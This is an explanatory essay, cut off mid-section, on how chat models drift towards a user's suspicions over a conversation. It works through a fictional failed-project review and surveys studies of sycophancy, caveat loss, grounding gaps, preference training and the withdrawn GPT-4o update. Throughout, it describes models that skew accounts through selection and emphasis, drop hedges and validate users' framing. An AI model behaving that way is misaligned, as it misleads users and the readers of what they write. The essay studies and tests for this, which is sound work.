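# Why language models fill gaps to fit a user's expectations, and how the drift builds up over a conversation

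## What this drift is, with an example

A chat model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes replies to what a person types. When people describe their own affairs to it, they leave gaps, such as a motive nobody stated, a cause they half suspect, or a missing step in the middle. The model often has to fill these gaps to make the account coherent and give a useful reply. Most of this gap-filling is harmless, but over a long conversation the model can keep filling gaps in ways that fit what the user is already inclined to believe. Drift is a change over the course of a conversation in how the model presents a matter, towards the user's assumptions and without evidence that warrants it. The result can be a skewed picture, which is an account that misleads as a whole through selection and emphasis, even if each statement in it is true.

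### A project review

In this fictional example, a team leader at a logistics company wants help writing a review of a failed project, a new stock-tracking system for a warehouse. The conversation lasts six rounds. Each round has two turns, the user's message and the reply.

The user begins with three facts. A supplier delivered a data interface seven weeks late, the team agreed in February to add a second warehouse to the plan, and in March the manager moved one of the five developers to another project. The user then voices a suspicion about the manager, "I sometimes wonder if he wanted it to fail." The model proposes an outline with a heading for each fact. It adds that the manager's decision may have played a part, though there could be ordinary reasons for it, and asks whether anything else about his involvement stood out.

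In the second round, the user recalls that the manager missed three of the eight steering meetings, and the model replies that these absences, on top of the developer's transfer, would have left the team with less backing. In the third, the user mentions that the manager asked for a new cost forecast two weeks before the company cancelled the project. The model writes, "That fits the pattern you describe." The user had described three events and a suspicion, but had never used the word "pattern". With that phrase, the model treats the suspicion as something the user has already established, though the phrase is hard to call false because three acts by one person do make a sequence of sorts.

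The user next asks for a draft of the section on causes. The draft opens with the three things the manager did, then turns to "some delay on the supplier's side" and a change in scope. In the fifth round, the user asks whether the manager's part was decisive. The model answers that, going by what the user has told it, his decisions "come up again and again". They come up so often largely because the model asked about him in the first round.

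Finally the user pastes in the company's template and asks for two sentences to go under the heading "Why the project failed". The model writes: "The project failed after its manager moved a developer off the team, stayed away from steering meetings and asked for a new cost forecast. Supplier delays and a change in scope added to the difficulty." The first sentence is true because "after" only gives the order of events, but under that heading readers will think the manager's actions caused the failure.

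| Round | What the reply selected | What it left out | Which caveat disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager, as the subject of its one question | Any question about the supplier or the second warehouse | None so far |
| 2 | The missed meetings, joined to the transfer | The five meetings he attended | "There could be ordinary reasons" |
| 3 | The forecast, as part of a "pattern" | That most managers of a late project would ask for one | "May have played a part" |
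| 4 | The manager's acts, in first place | The figure of seven weeks | That his motive was only something the user wondered about |
| 5 | How often he comes up | That the model had steered the talk towards him | None; the reply adds one, "going by what you have told me" |
| 6 | The manager's acts, as the main sentence | His own account, which nobody had sought | "Going by what you have told me" |

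The two facts the user added along the way hardly bear on the manager's motive, because a busy manager and a hostile one would both miss meetings and want to know what a late project would cost. Between the first message and the last reply, the claim went from a passing thought to the opening line of a company document, with almost no new evidence to support it.

Experiments have found models doing several of these things separately. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with six facts stipulated as true, three in favour of a decision and three against. Each model summarised the same facts twice, once neutrally and once under an instruction that an institution wanted, for instance, more people to enrol. The researchers scored which facts the summary included, how much text each side got, which facts came first, whether the numbers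 were kept, and how favourable the wording was. With the institutional goal in place, the models still included about 99% of the facts on both sides, but the order and wording changed. Favourable facts moved ahead of unfavourable ones (a mean shift of 0.106, where 1 would mean that every pair had swapped places), and all 12 configurations worded their summaries more favourably to the goal. Workplace scenarios were among the most affected, while legal ones showed almost no effect for most models. The project review follows the typical pattern, since it still mentions the supplier's delay but leaves it to the second sentence. The study shows that a model can tilt an account while keeping nearly every fact. But it tested single replies from models that had been told explicitly what somebody wanted, so it does not establish that a user's passing suspicion is enough to cause the same tilt.

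Models also drop caveats when they simply paraphrase. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on paraphrasing or rewriting single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and measured whether the result sounded more or less certain than the original. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise the certainty than to lower it. In one case, a radiology sentence offered lung disease as one of several possible explanations, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. On the medical sentences, one Claude model had raised the certainty in 20% of examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. The models had no user's view to please in this experiment, so rewriting alone can evidently remove hedges. That accounts for part of the table's last column but not for the direction of the change, because a general tendency to raise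 certainty would also have made the supplier's share of the blame sound more certain.

The finding closest to the example comes from experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which people discussed interpersonal disputes with a model. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that replies from the more agreeable version were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

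### What the model reads, and how training shaped it

The word "pattern" matters after round three because a chat model processes the whole conversation again from the beginning at every turn. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that the input for each turn is all the previous conversation plus the new user message, and that the reply then becomes part of the input for the next turn. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". Developers can have OpenAI's system link the replies together automatically, but the earlier text is still part of the input, and OpenAI charges for it each time.

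A model's context is all the text it reads when it writes a reply. In round six, the context contains the user's hedged first message, the phrase about the pattern and the draft that put the manager first, and the model has no other record of what happened. The context marks who wrote each message, but that helps little here because the phrase itself credits the user with the pattern.

A very long conversation can exceed the context's maximum size. Some chat interfaces then drop the oldest text first. Others use what Anthropic calls compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with an automatic summary. Either way, "I sometimes wonder" would be among the first words at risk of being lost.

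A model has only the current conversation to work from unless it has a memory feature. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes by topic as a person chats, the notes can cover the people in that person's work and life, and the feature is on by default for individual plans. Deleting a conversation does not delete the notes that came from it. ChatGPT has a background process, introduced in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, that draws on many past chats to build a picture of the user for future ones. A note that a manager undermined a project could therefore reach a new conversation without any of the exchanges that produced it.

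A language model goes through two stages of training before it talks with users. In the first, pretraining, it learns to continue text from an enormous collection of writing, and so learns what kind of text tends to follow what. That collection "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

In preference training, human raters, or a model of their judgements, score alternative answers, and training moves the language model towards the higher-scoring ones. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes this as learning to optimise for human approval, which is not necessarily the same as learning to be truthful or helpful.

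### What sets drift apart from its neighbours

The best-known fault of language models is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. A sentence-by-sentence check of the project review would find no such statement. The definition is disputed, however. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) counts any output that implies a false claim, so the round-six summary would qualify if the manager's actions did not in fact cause the project to fail. The narrower definition is more useful for studying drift because the two faults require different checks. Comparing a sentence with the records can show that it is false, but detecting a skewed picture built from accurate sentences requires asking what else the records contain.

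Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Many studies test whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects without offering anything new. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists this behavior as "stance instability under pressure". The team leader never objected, and the model had no earlier verdict to abandon. Two other behaviors on the list are closer to this case, omission and certainty matching (adjusting the model's confidence to the user's). Even certainty matching does not quite fit, because at round three the model sounded surer than the user did.

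Flattery is easier to distinguish from this drift. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement, where a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which concerns how highly the model rates that position or the person who holds it. The project review contains no compliments, and a businesslike summary can be as skewed as a gushing one. A warm reply can also be independent of the user's view. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took comments from an online forum that told people they had behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them in a more receptive tone. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet common measures of social sycophancy, which look for things like validation and indirectness, rated the rewritten comments as considerably more sycophantic. Such a measure could flag a kind reply that kept its verdict and miss the skewed summary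 in round six.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers the example, because it does not require a factual error. A reply is sycophantic if the user has hinted at a belief or wish, the reply moves towards it, and the move makes the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or dropping relevant alternatives. The final summary meets all three conditions. The earlier replies are less clear-cut. It is reasonable to ask a follow-up question about the manager, and to remark that absences leave a team with less backing, so a rater who saw only round two would probably not object. Drift develops over a series of replies, so a test that judges them one at a time can miss it.

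A model should still revise its first impression when it has grounds to. If the user had produced an email in which the manager asked the supplier to slow down, moving towards the user's suspicion would have been sound. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge such revisions by the support available when the model makes them, whatever later proves true. By that test, the email would justify the change even if it turned out to be a forgery. The summary in round six would still be a case of drift even if the manager really had set out to wreck the project, because nothing in the conversation gave grounds for it.

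### Four explanations

Researchers have, in effect, offered four explanations for this. The first is that gap-filling is ordinary cooperative conversation, in which a helpful listener accepts what the speaker takes for granted and builds on it. The second is that preference training may have taught the model that answers close to the user's view score well. The third is that a model's own inferences stay in the conversation and become material for later ones. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes this process in theory, without an experiment. The fourth is a feedback loop between person and model. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop with a "factual" sycophant, a modelled chatbot that says only true things but picks the ones that best support what the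 user has just said.

All four can be true together. In the project review, a cooperative question could have prompted the second complaint, and preference training could have made an agreeable answer to it more likely. The word "pattern" would then have stayed in the context for the rest of the conversation, where the user could read it too and look for the next thing that fitted it.

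## The view that filling gaps is ordinary cooperative conversation

Speakers leave out what they expect listeners to fill in, and listeners fill it in, usually without noticing. On this view, a chat model that completes a user's account is doing what any competent listener does, and a skewed picture is an occasional by-product of a useful habit. Philosophers and psychologists have explained how people do this, and although they weren't writing about chatbots, their accounts make it fairly clear when filling gaps is safe.

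### How people do it

Common ground is what the people in a conversation take to be shared and settled. In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002) defines it in terms of acceptance, which is weaker than belief. A claim is common ground if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. To accept a claim is to treat it as true for some reason, which may be temporary, as when people grant a point for the sake of argument.

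In Stalnaker's example, Alice turns down a meeting by saying, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob may not have known that Alice had a sister, but from then on they both take it for granted that she does. Bob is right to accept this, because people generally know whether they have sisters. If he replies that her sister can take a bus, he rejects the excuse but still accepts that she has a sister. A listener can therefore dispute everything a speaker asserts and still accept what she assumed.

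The philosopher David Lewis named this process accommodation. Listeners silently accept an assumption a speaker has made so that the conversation can go on. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) argues that if a remark needs an assumption to make sense, the assumption comes into force as soon as someone makes the remark, "provided that nobody objects". Anyone who hears "All Fred's children are asleep" assumes that Fred has children, so it would be odd to add "and Fred has children". Lewis contrasts conversation, where the shared assumptions tend to adjust to fit what people say, with baseball, where the score doesn't adjust to fit what players do. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and the count stays at three.

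The default subject of a conversation can shift in the same way when people talk about something else for long enough. Lewis describes sitting in a room with a cat called Bruce, where "the cat" means Bruce. After a few sentences about Albert, a cat in New Zealand, "the cat" means Albert, although nobody announced the change.

The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues studied how people check that they understand each other. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) explain that one person offers a description, and both parties repair, expand or replace it until they accept the same version. Both want to minimize their joint effort, so the listener normally accepts by letting the next contribution begin. When that seems risky, people ask. In one English lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, something like a president or mayor, and the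 teacher replies, "Oh, like a head girl?" Such checks keep the common ground accurate as it grows. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that people have to update it "moment by moment" to coordinate at all.

The case for gap-filling is strong, but it depends on certain conditions. Bob can trust Alice about her sister because Alice is in a position to know. Silence can count as acceptance because listeners normally speak up when they disagree and can ask a short question when they are in doubt.

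### Where models depart from people

The lesson about the head girl comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections (emotional support, English teaching and persuading people to give to charity) and had GPT-3.5 write the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's messages from the same preceding conversation the human had seen. Where the teacher had asked her question, the model congratulated the student and remarked that leading a class is a big responsibility. The researchers counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain any of these. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of human messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 11% of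 the model's, and the model never asked for clarification. Preference training tended to widen the gap between the model and humans.

GPT-3.5 was playing a part in that experiment, whereas *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real conversations between users and several OpenAI models. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their messages and the models in 2%, but people who played the assistant in a comparison set also asked only 2% of the time, which makes the difference less telling. The models differed more from human assistants on other measures. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models, whereas the ratio between two humans was 1.7. Models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, against 5% for human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns when talking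 to a model, but in only 3% when talking to a person.

With a model, then, most of the checking falls to the user, who will correct a guess only if she notices it and minds. She is likely to let a guess that suits her pass, which meets Lewis's condition that nobody objects, so that condition is a weak safeguard in the cases where drift is likely.

The same researchers built a test from 1,740 opening messages to see whether models ask questions at the right moments. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rightly went ahead 96% of the time when no question was needed, but when one was needed, they asked it about 2% of the time. More recently, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) used puzzles with a known number of missing facts, and found that models were more likely to stop asking too early when more facts were missing, whereas a cooperative listener would be less likely to.

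A question can also contain a false assumption. Someone who asks "Why did the bakery change its recipe?" assumes that it did, and a listener who knows it didn't should say so. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which models failed to challenge unsupported beliefs because of a pressure to accommodate. How the user words the belief seems to matter a good deal. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models on 18 ways of expressing a belief, such as "I think" and "I suppose". Earlier work had reported that models have trouble acknowledging that a user holds a false belief, and with some of these phrasings the trouble shrank or disappeared. The experiment did not cover assumptions contained in "why" questions, which are presumably easier to miss than beliefs introduced with a phrase like "I think".

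### What happens to an early guess

An underspecified request leaves out information the task needs. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models cope with such requests. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents.

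In one of the arithmetic problems, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. It receives the facts in pieces, first that he makes 20 an hour, then that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last piece will answer three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because with the melting Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was given in pieces over several turns than when it was given all at once. Splitting the instruction explained little of this drop by itself, since models that received all the pieces as a list in a single message kept 95% of their original performance. The models mainly became less reliable. Their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.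 The researchers found that models offered complete solutions too soon, made up the missing details, and then relied on those early answers even after the user had supplied the real details. Longer replies contained more assumptions, which could make it harder to tell what the user had required from what the model had added.

In one variant, the user repeated every piece in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when given the same pieces with no earlier conversation. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the remaining 14-point gap must be due to the earlier conversation.

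Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the experiment with newer models and revealed the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2's score still fell from over 90% to 48.5%. They nevertheless defend the early guess, arguing that users generally want a provisional answer straight away, so it is sensible for a model to assume the most likely meaning and get on with the task. In their account, the problem arises later, when the user adds another fragment and the model reads it as confirming the guess. The model is then following the rule that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observed, in which moving on counts as acceptance, even though the user hasn't accepted the guess.

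Liu and colleagues also argue that better training alone cannot solve the problem, because the conversation lacks information the model needs. That is true halfway through, but by the end the user has supplied all the pieces, and Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) show in *Found in Conversation* that training can then help a great deal. They trained small models to answer a piecemeal conversation as they would answer the full instruction, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Holding on to an early guess is therefore avoidable, but models still do it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews the research up to this autumn and concludes that models may rely too heavily on earlier wrong turns, although they can often correct a mistake once someone shows them where it is.

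These tasks have right answers, and the later pieces often contradict the guess. When a user describes a quarrel or a colleague, a later detail like the melting snowballs may never come along to expose the mistake, so an early guess could last even longer. The simulated users had no opinion about what the answer should be, so the experiments show that models guess early and keep their guesses, but not that the guesses lean towards what a user wants to hear. To explain why they would, the cooperative view has to rely on accommodation, where the model fills the gap according to the user's own assumption.

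### When accommodation distorts

The main objection to the cooperative view is that accommodation is safe only while people remember which claims are assumptions. Stalnaker's definition lets people accept something for the length of a conversation and then drop it, but a model's context does not reliably record which statements were accepted that way. An assumption that the model granted for the sake of argument can reappear five replies later, worded like a fact from the records. If the user then pastes that reply into a document, it reaches readers who never agreed to the assumption. The person who made the assumption may also have been in no position to settle it. The team leader in the project review did not know what his manager wanted, whereas Alice does know whether she has a sister.

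Defenders of gap-filling reply that users want continuity and relevance. Larson complains in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models* that models keep reopening matters the user has already settled. Someone who asks what follows from a diagnosis does not want to be asked whether there was one. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 study that a program that always checked would be irritating.

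That is a good argument against constant questioning, but it does not justify dropping the label. Larson's example is conditional reasoning, in which a person works out what follows *given* the diagnosis. A model can do the same with a suspicion. "If he did want it to fail, the transfer would fit" carries the conversation forward just as well as "the transfer fits the pattern", and it still marks the suspicion as an assumption. The label matters more for assumptions about what another person secretly intended, which are usually open to doubt, than for a user's report of having had a biopsy, which there is rarely any reason to doubt.

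### Telling distortion from sound updating

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model is right to move its answer somewhat towards it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures whether the answer moves further than the evidence warrants by asking a model the same question in three ways. In one version nobody gives an opinion, in another a named third party believes some outcome is likely, and in the third the user does. If the model responds only to the information in an opinion, it should make little difference whose opinion it is.

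They measure the shift in log-odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. Independent pieces of evidence simply add up on this scale. The extra shift due to the user is

log[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − log[p(third party) / (1 − p(third party))],

where each p is the probability that the model gives in that version. The questions had no certain answer, for instance how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.40 in total when the user gave an opinion, but 0.32 of that also appeared when the opinion came from a stranger. Only 0.08 was special to the user. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the user's share was 0.07, which would move an estimate of 50% to about 52%. For the smallest Llama model it was 1.16, enough to move 50% to 76%.

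Without a control, all of GPT-4o-mini's shift would have looked like sycophancy. But the control is imperfect, because a user describing her own workplace has seen things a stranger has not, so her opinion may deserve some extra weight.

Atwell and colleagues therefore also compare each answer with the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates of how likely the claim was beforehand and how well the evidence fits it. If the model had already overreacted to the evidence, adding the user's opinion generally made the error worse. If it had underreacted, the opinion moved its answer closer to that probability, though for a bad reason.

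*BeliefShift* applies a similar idea across many conversations. It contains 2,400 simulated user histories, each 10 to 50 sessions long. In some sessions the user sees new evidence and changes her mind, and in others she sees none. After each session, the model estimates her current views on a scale from −1 to 1. The benchmark's evidence sensitivity index is the share of evidence sessions in which the estimate moved by more than 0.15, minus the share of no-evidence sessions in which it did. A model whose estimate moved that much in 70% of evidence sessions and 20% of no-evidence sessions would score 0.5. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and a small Llama 3 model 0.19.

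All of these are 2024 models, and the index measures their estimates of the user's views rather than their replies to her. Those estimates still matter because drift can begin when a model treats a user's view as firmer than she has expressed. *BeliefShift* also has a separate drift score, but it is hard to trust because its formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's real view. If the user's view has not changed, the model gets a perfect score however much its estimate has changed.

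### A paired-framing test

A simpler check, the paired-framing test, needs no special benchmark. A tester asks a model the same question under opposite stated assumptions and compares the answers. Suppose a café's takings fell in June, and the owner has eight relevant facts. Four suggest that a new menu put customers off, and four suggest that roadworks outside did. The tester gives the model all eight and asks how likely it is that the menu was the main cause. The tester adds "I suspect it's the menu" to one version of the message, "I suspect it's the roadworks" to another, and nothing to a third.

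The owner's hunch is some evidence about the cause. If owners in this position are one and a half times as likely to suspect the true cause as the wrong one, the hunch should multiply or divide the odds by 1.5, depending on which cause the owner suspects. All the numbers here are invented.

| The owner says | Model's estimate for the menu | Log-odds | Warranted estimate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
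| Nothing | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | −0.41 |
| "I suspect it's the menu" | 65% | 0.62 | 50% | 0.00 |
| "I suspect it's the roadworks" | 25% | −1.10 | 31% | −0.81 |

The model's answers under the two framings differ by 1.72 in log-odds. The owner's hunch justifies a difference of 0.81, so the remaining 0.91 is distortion. In practice, nobody knows exactly how much weight the hunch deserves, but the tester can estimate this roughly by attributing the hunch to someone equally well placed to judge, such as the owner's business partner.

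The test can also continue over several rounds. Suppose both versions of the conversation now include the fact that sales fell only during the hours when the road was closed, and that this halves the odds that the menu is to blame. Both answers should drop by 0.69 in log-odds, so the gap between them should stay the same. If the menu version moves only from 65% to 60% while the roadworks version moves from 25% to 14%, the gap has grown to 2.22 because the model gave the new fact less weight in the conversation where it went against what the user expected.

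Checking whether each sentence is true would not detect any of this, because the error lies in the facts left out. Suppose the tester asks for a five-sentence summary instead of a number. The menu version uses all four facts against the menu and one about the roadworks, and the roadworks version does the reverse. All ten sentences are true. If each fact shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, the eight facts cancel out and should leave a reader at 40%. But each summary omits three facts from one side, which leaves three on the other side uncancelled. A reader who sees only the menu summary will end up at 69%, and one who sees only the roadworks summary at 16%.

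## The view that training for approval tilts each answer

The cooperative view explains why a model accepts a user's assumptions, but not why it would do so more readily than a human listener. Preference training may be the reason. If the people who score a model's answers slightly favour those that agree with the user, training can turn this preference into a strong habit, even if nobody asked for agreement.

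### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Preference training starts with raters, who see a request with two possible answers and pick the one they think is better. They may be paid workers or users of the product, and some developers also use another language model.

Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a number called its reward. They choose the numbers so that differences between them predict the raters' choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

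P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. It follows that the reward gap equals the log-odds that raters prefer A. If they choose A half the time, the gap is zero. If they choose it 55% of the time, the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

In the last step, training changes the language model so that its answers earn more reward. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, so developers also hold the language model near its starting point. They maximise

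average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

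In round two of the project review, the user recalls that the manager missed three steering meetings. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to connect the absences with the developer's transfer, which agrees with the user's suspicion, or to point out that the manager attended the other five. Raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the agreeing reply's odds by exp(0.2/0.1), about 7.4, which raises its probability to about 88% and leaves the other reply at about 12%. The numbers are illustrative, but the table shows how strongly the result depends on β.

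| Raters who prefer the agreeing reply | Reward gap | Its final probability if β = 1 | Its final probability if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |

With β at 1, the model agrees exactly as often as raters prefer agreement. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the model's log-odds of agreeing ten times the raters' log-odds of preferring agreement.

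The effect also depends on how probable the agreeing reply was before training. One that began at 1% would reach only 7% under the same training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general result that training hardly changes an answer the model is already confident of, whatever the user thinks. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) A model is seldom that confident about how to fill a gap in a user's story. Nobody has told it why the manager missed the meetings, so several explanations start with a reasonable probability, and a small difference in reward can decide between them.

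Training may not make agreement more common overall, even if raters favor it in most kinds of comparison. Rewards follow the log-odds of winning, so one heavy loss can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose agreeing replies win 55% of the time in nine kinds of comparison out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is blatant. Their average log-odds are −0.11, so light training would make agreement rarer overall. But the formula treats each reply separately, so training could nearly eliminate the blatant flattery that raters notice while the subtle flattery they miss still gained on replies that correct the user.

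Real training only approximates the exact solution, because it uses a limited number of comparisons and the model cannot adjust every probability independently. So the formula is better evidence for the direction of the tilt than for its size.

### What raters actually reward

The idea that raters' preferences cause sycophancy was largely conjecture until Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined raters' comparisons of answers in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. In one test, a user asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong poet. Every assistant could identify the right poet when asked directly, but they frequently repeated the wrong name in the analysis without correcting it.

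The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of answers from comparison data that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so a 55% preference is a realistic effect size.

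Truthfulness also helped an answer win. When a user is wrong about a fact, truthfulness and agreement favor different answers, and the truthful one often wins. But if two summaries of the failed project are both accurate, truthfulness doesn't separate them, and agreement might decide between them. This is an inference from the regression, not a measured result, but it suggests that the effect of approval could be harder to resist when every sentence is true.

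Raters also struggle with errors that are hard to spot. Sharma and colleagues wrote persuasive answers supporting 266 misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. The model scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The persuasive answer usually scored below a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

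Newer work makes the general claim look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by researchers at Meta, graded how much answers validated the user in three datasets where people compared two answers. Most often the two were equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which is worth keeping in training.

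The exceptions matter for a case like the project review. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on models' answers. On moral and interpersonal claims that the graders judged invalid, the answer these voters preferred was more often the agreeable one, by a margin of 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the margin was −2 points. Who the raters are and what they think they are judging may therefore matter as much as any general human liking for agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will see nothing wrong with an answer that repeats it.

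They also measured how often reward models have the same bias. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then generated several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies to choose from increased, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on those 30–40% of questions and less often on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a substantial minority.

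### Validation without agreement on the facts

These experiments mostly measure whether a model endorses a claim. Social sycophancy is the tendency to affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image, whether or not the model agrees with the user's stated claims. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong…" If the model replies that the user did nothing wrong, it rejects the stated claim but gives the reassurance the user was probably hoping for. A test that counted agreement with stated claims would not count this reply as sycophantic.

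A neutral reply can have a similar effect. If someone describes a colleague as hostile and asks what to do, a list of sensible steps leaves the description standing. Cheng and colleagues left such cases out of their main measure and counted only explicit endorsements of the user's actions. Even so, 11 models endorsed them about 50% more often than human advisers did. In two experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than the less agreeable ones, which is the preference that the approval view needs. (The effect on those people's judgements is a separate matter.)

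*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image people try to maintain in company. One of the five behaviours it measures is accepting the user's framing. For example, someone who was nearly hit by a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless, and the reply offers tips for building confidence without suggesting that the fear might be sensible. On personal questions with no clear right answer, models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for human advisers.

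Accepting the user's framing is the closest of the five behaviours to the drift in the project review, but the evidence that raters reward it is weak. In 1,404 requests for personal advice from three collections of comparisons, the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the framing. The approval view therefore explains a soothing tone better than it explains a failure to question the user's premise. One possible defence of the view is that both answers in most pairs accepted the framing, so raters had little chance to reward a challenge. That would explain why the habit survived training, but not where it came from.

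### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of this mechanism in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

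The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. OpenAI says that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The buttons are an extreme case of the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues warn about, because the person rating a reply is the one whose views it may support or challenge.

OpenAI did not detect the problem in its checks before release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. The company was using approval to check a model it had trained partly on approval, so a bias present in both the training and the check would not have shown up.

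The episode is limited evidence because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

### Warmth, and learning what the grader wants

A controlled experiment suggests a less direct route from approval to agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, collected 3,667 chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving their meaning. They then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples, to train five models to imitate the rewritten replies. This training involved no raters or rewards.

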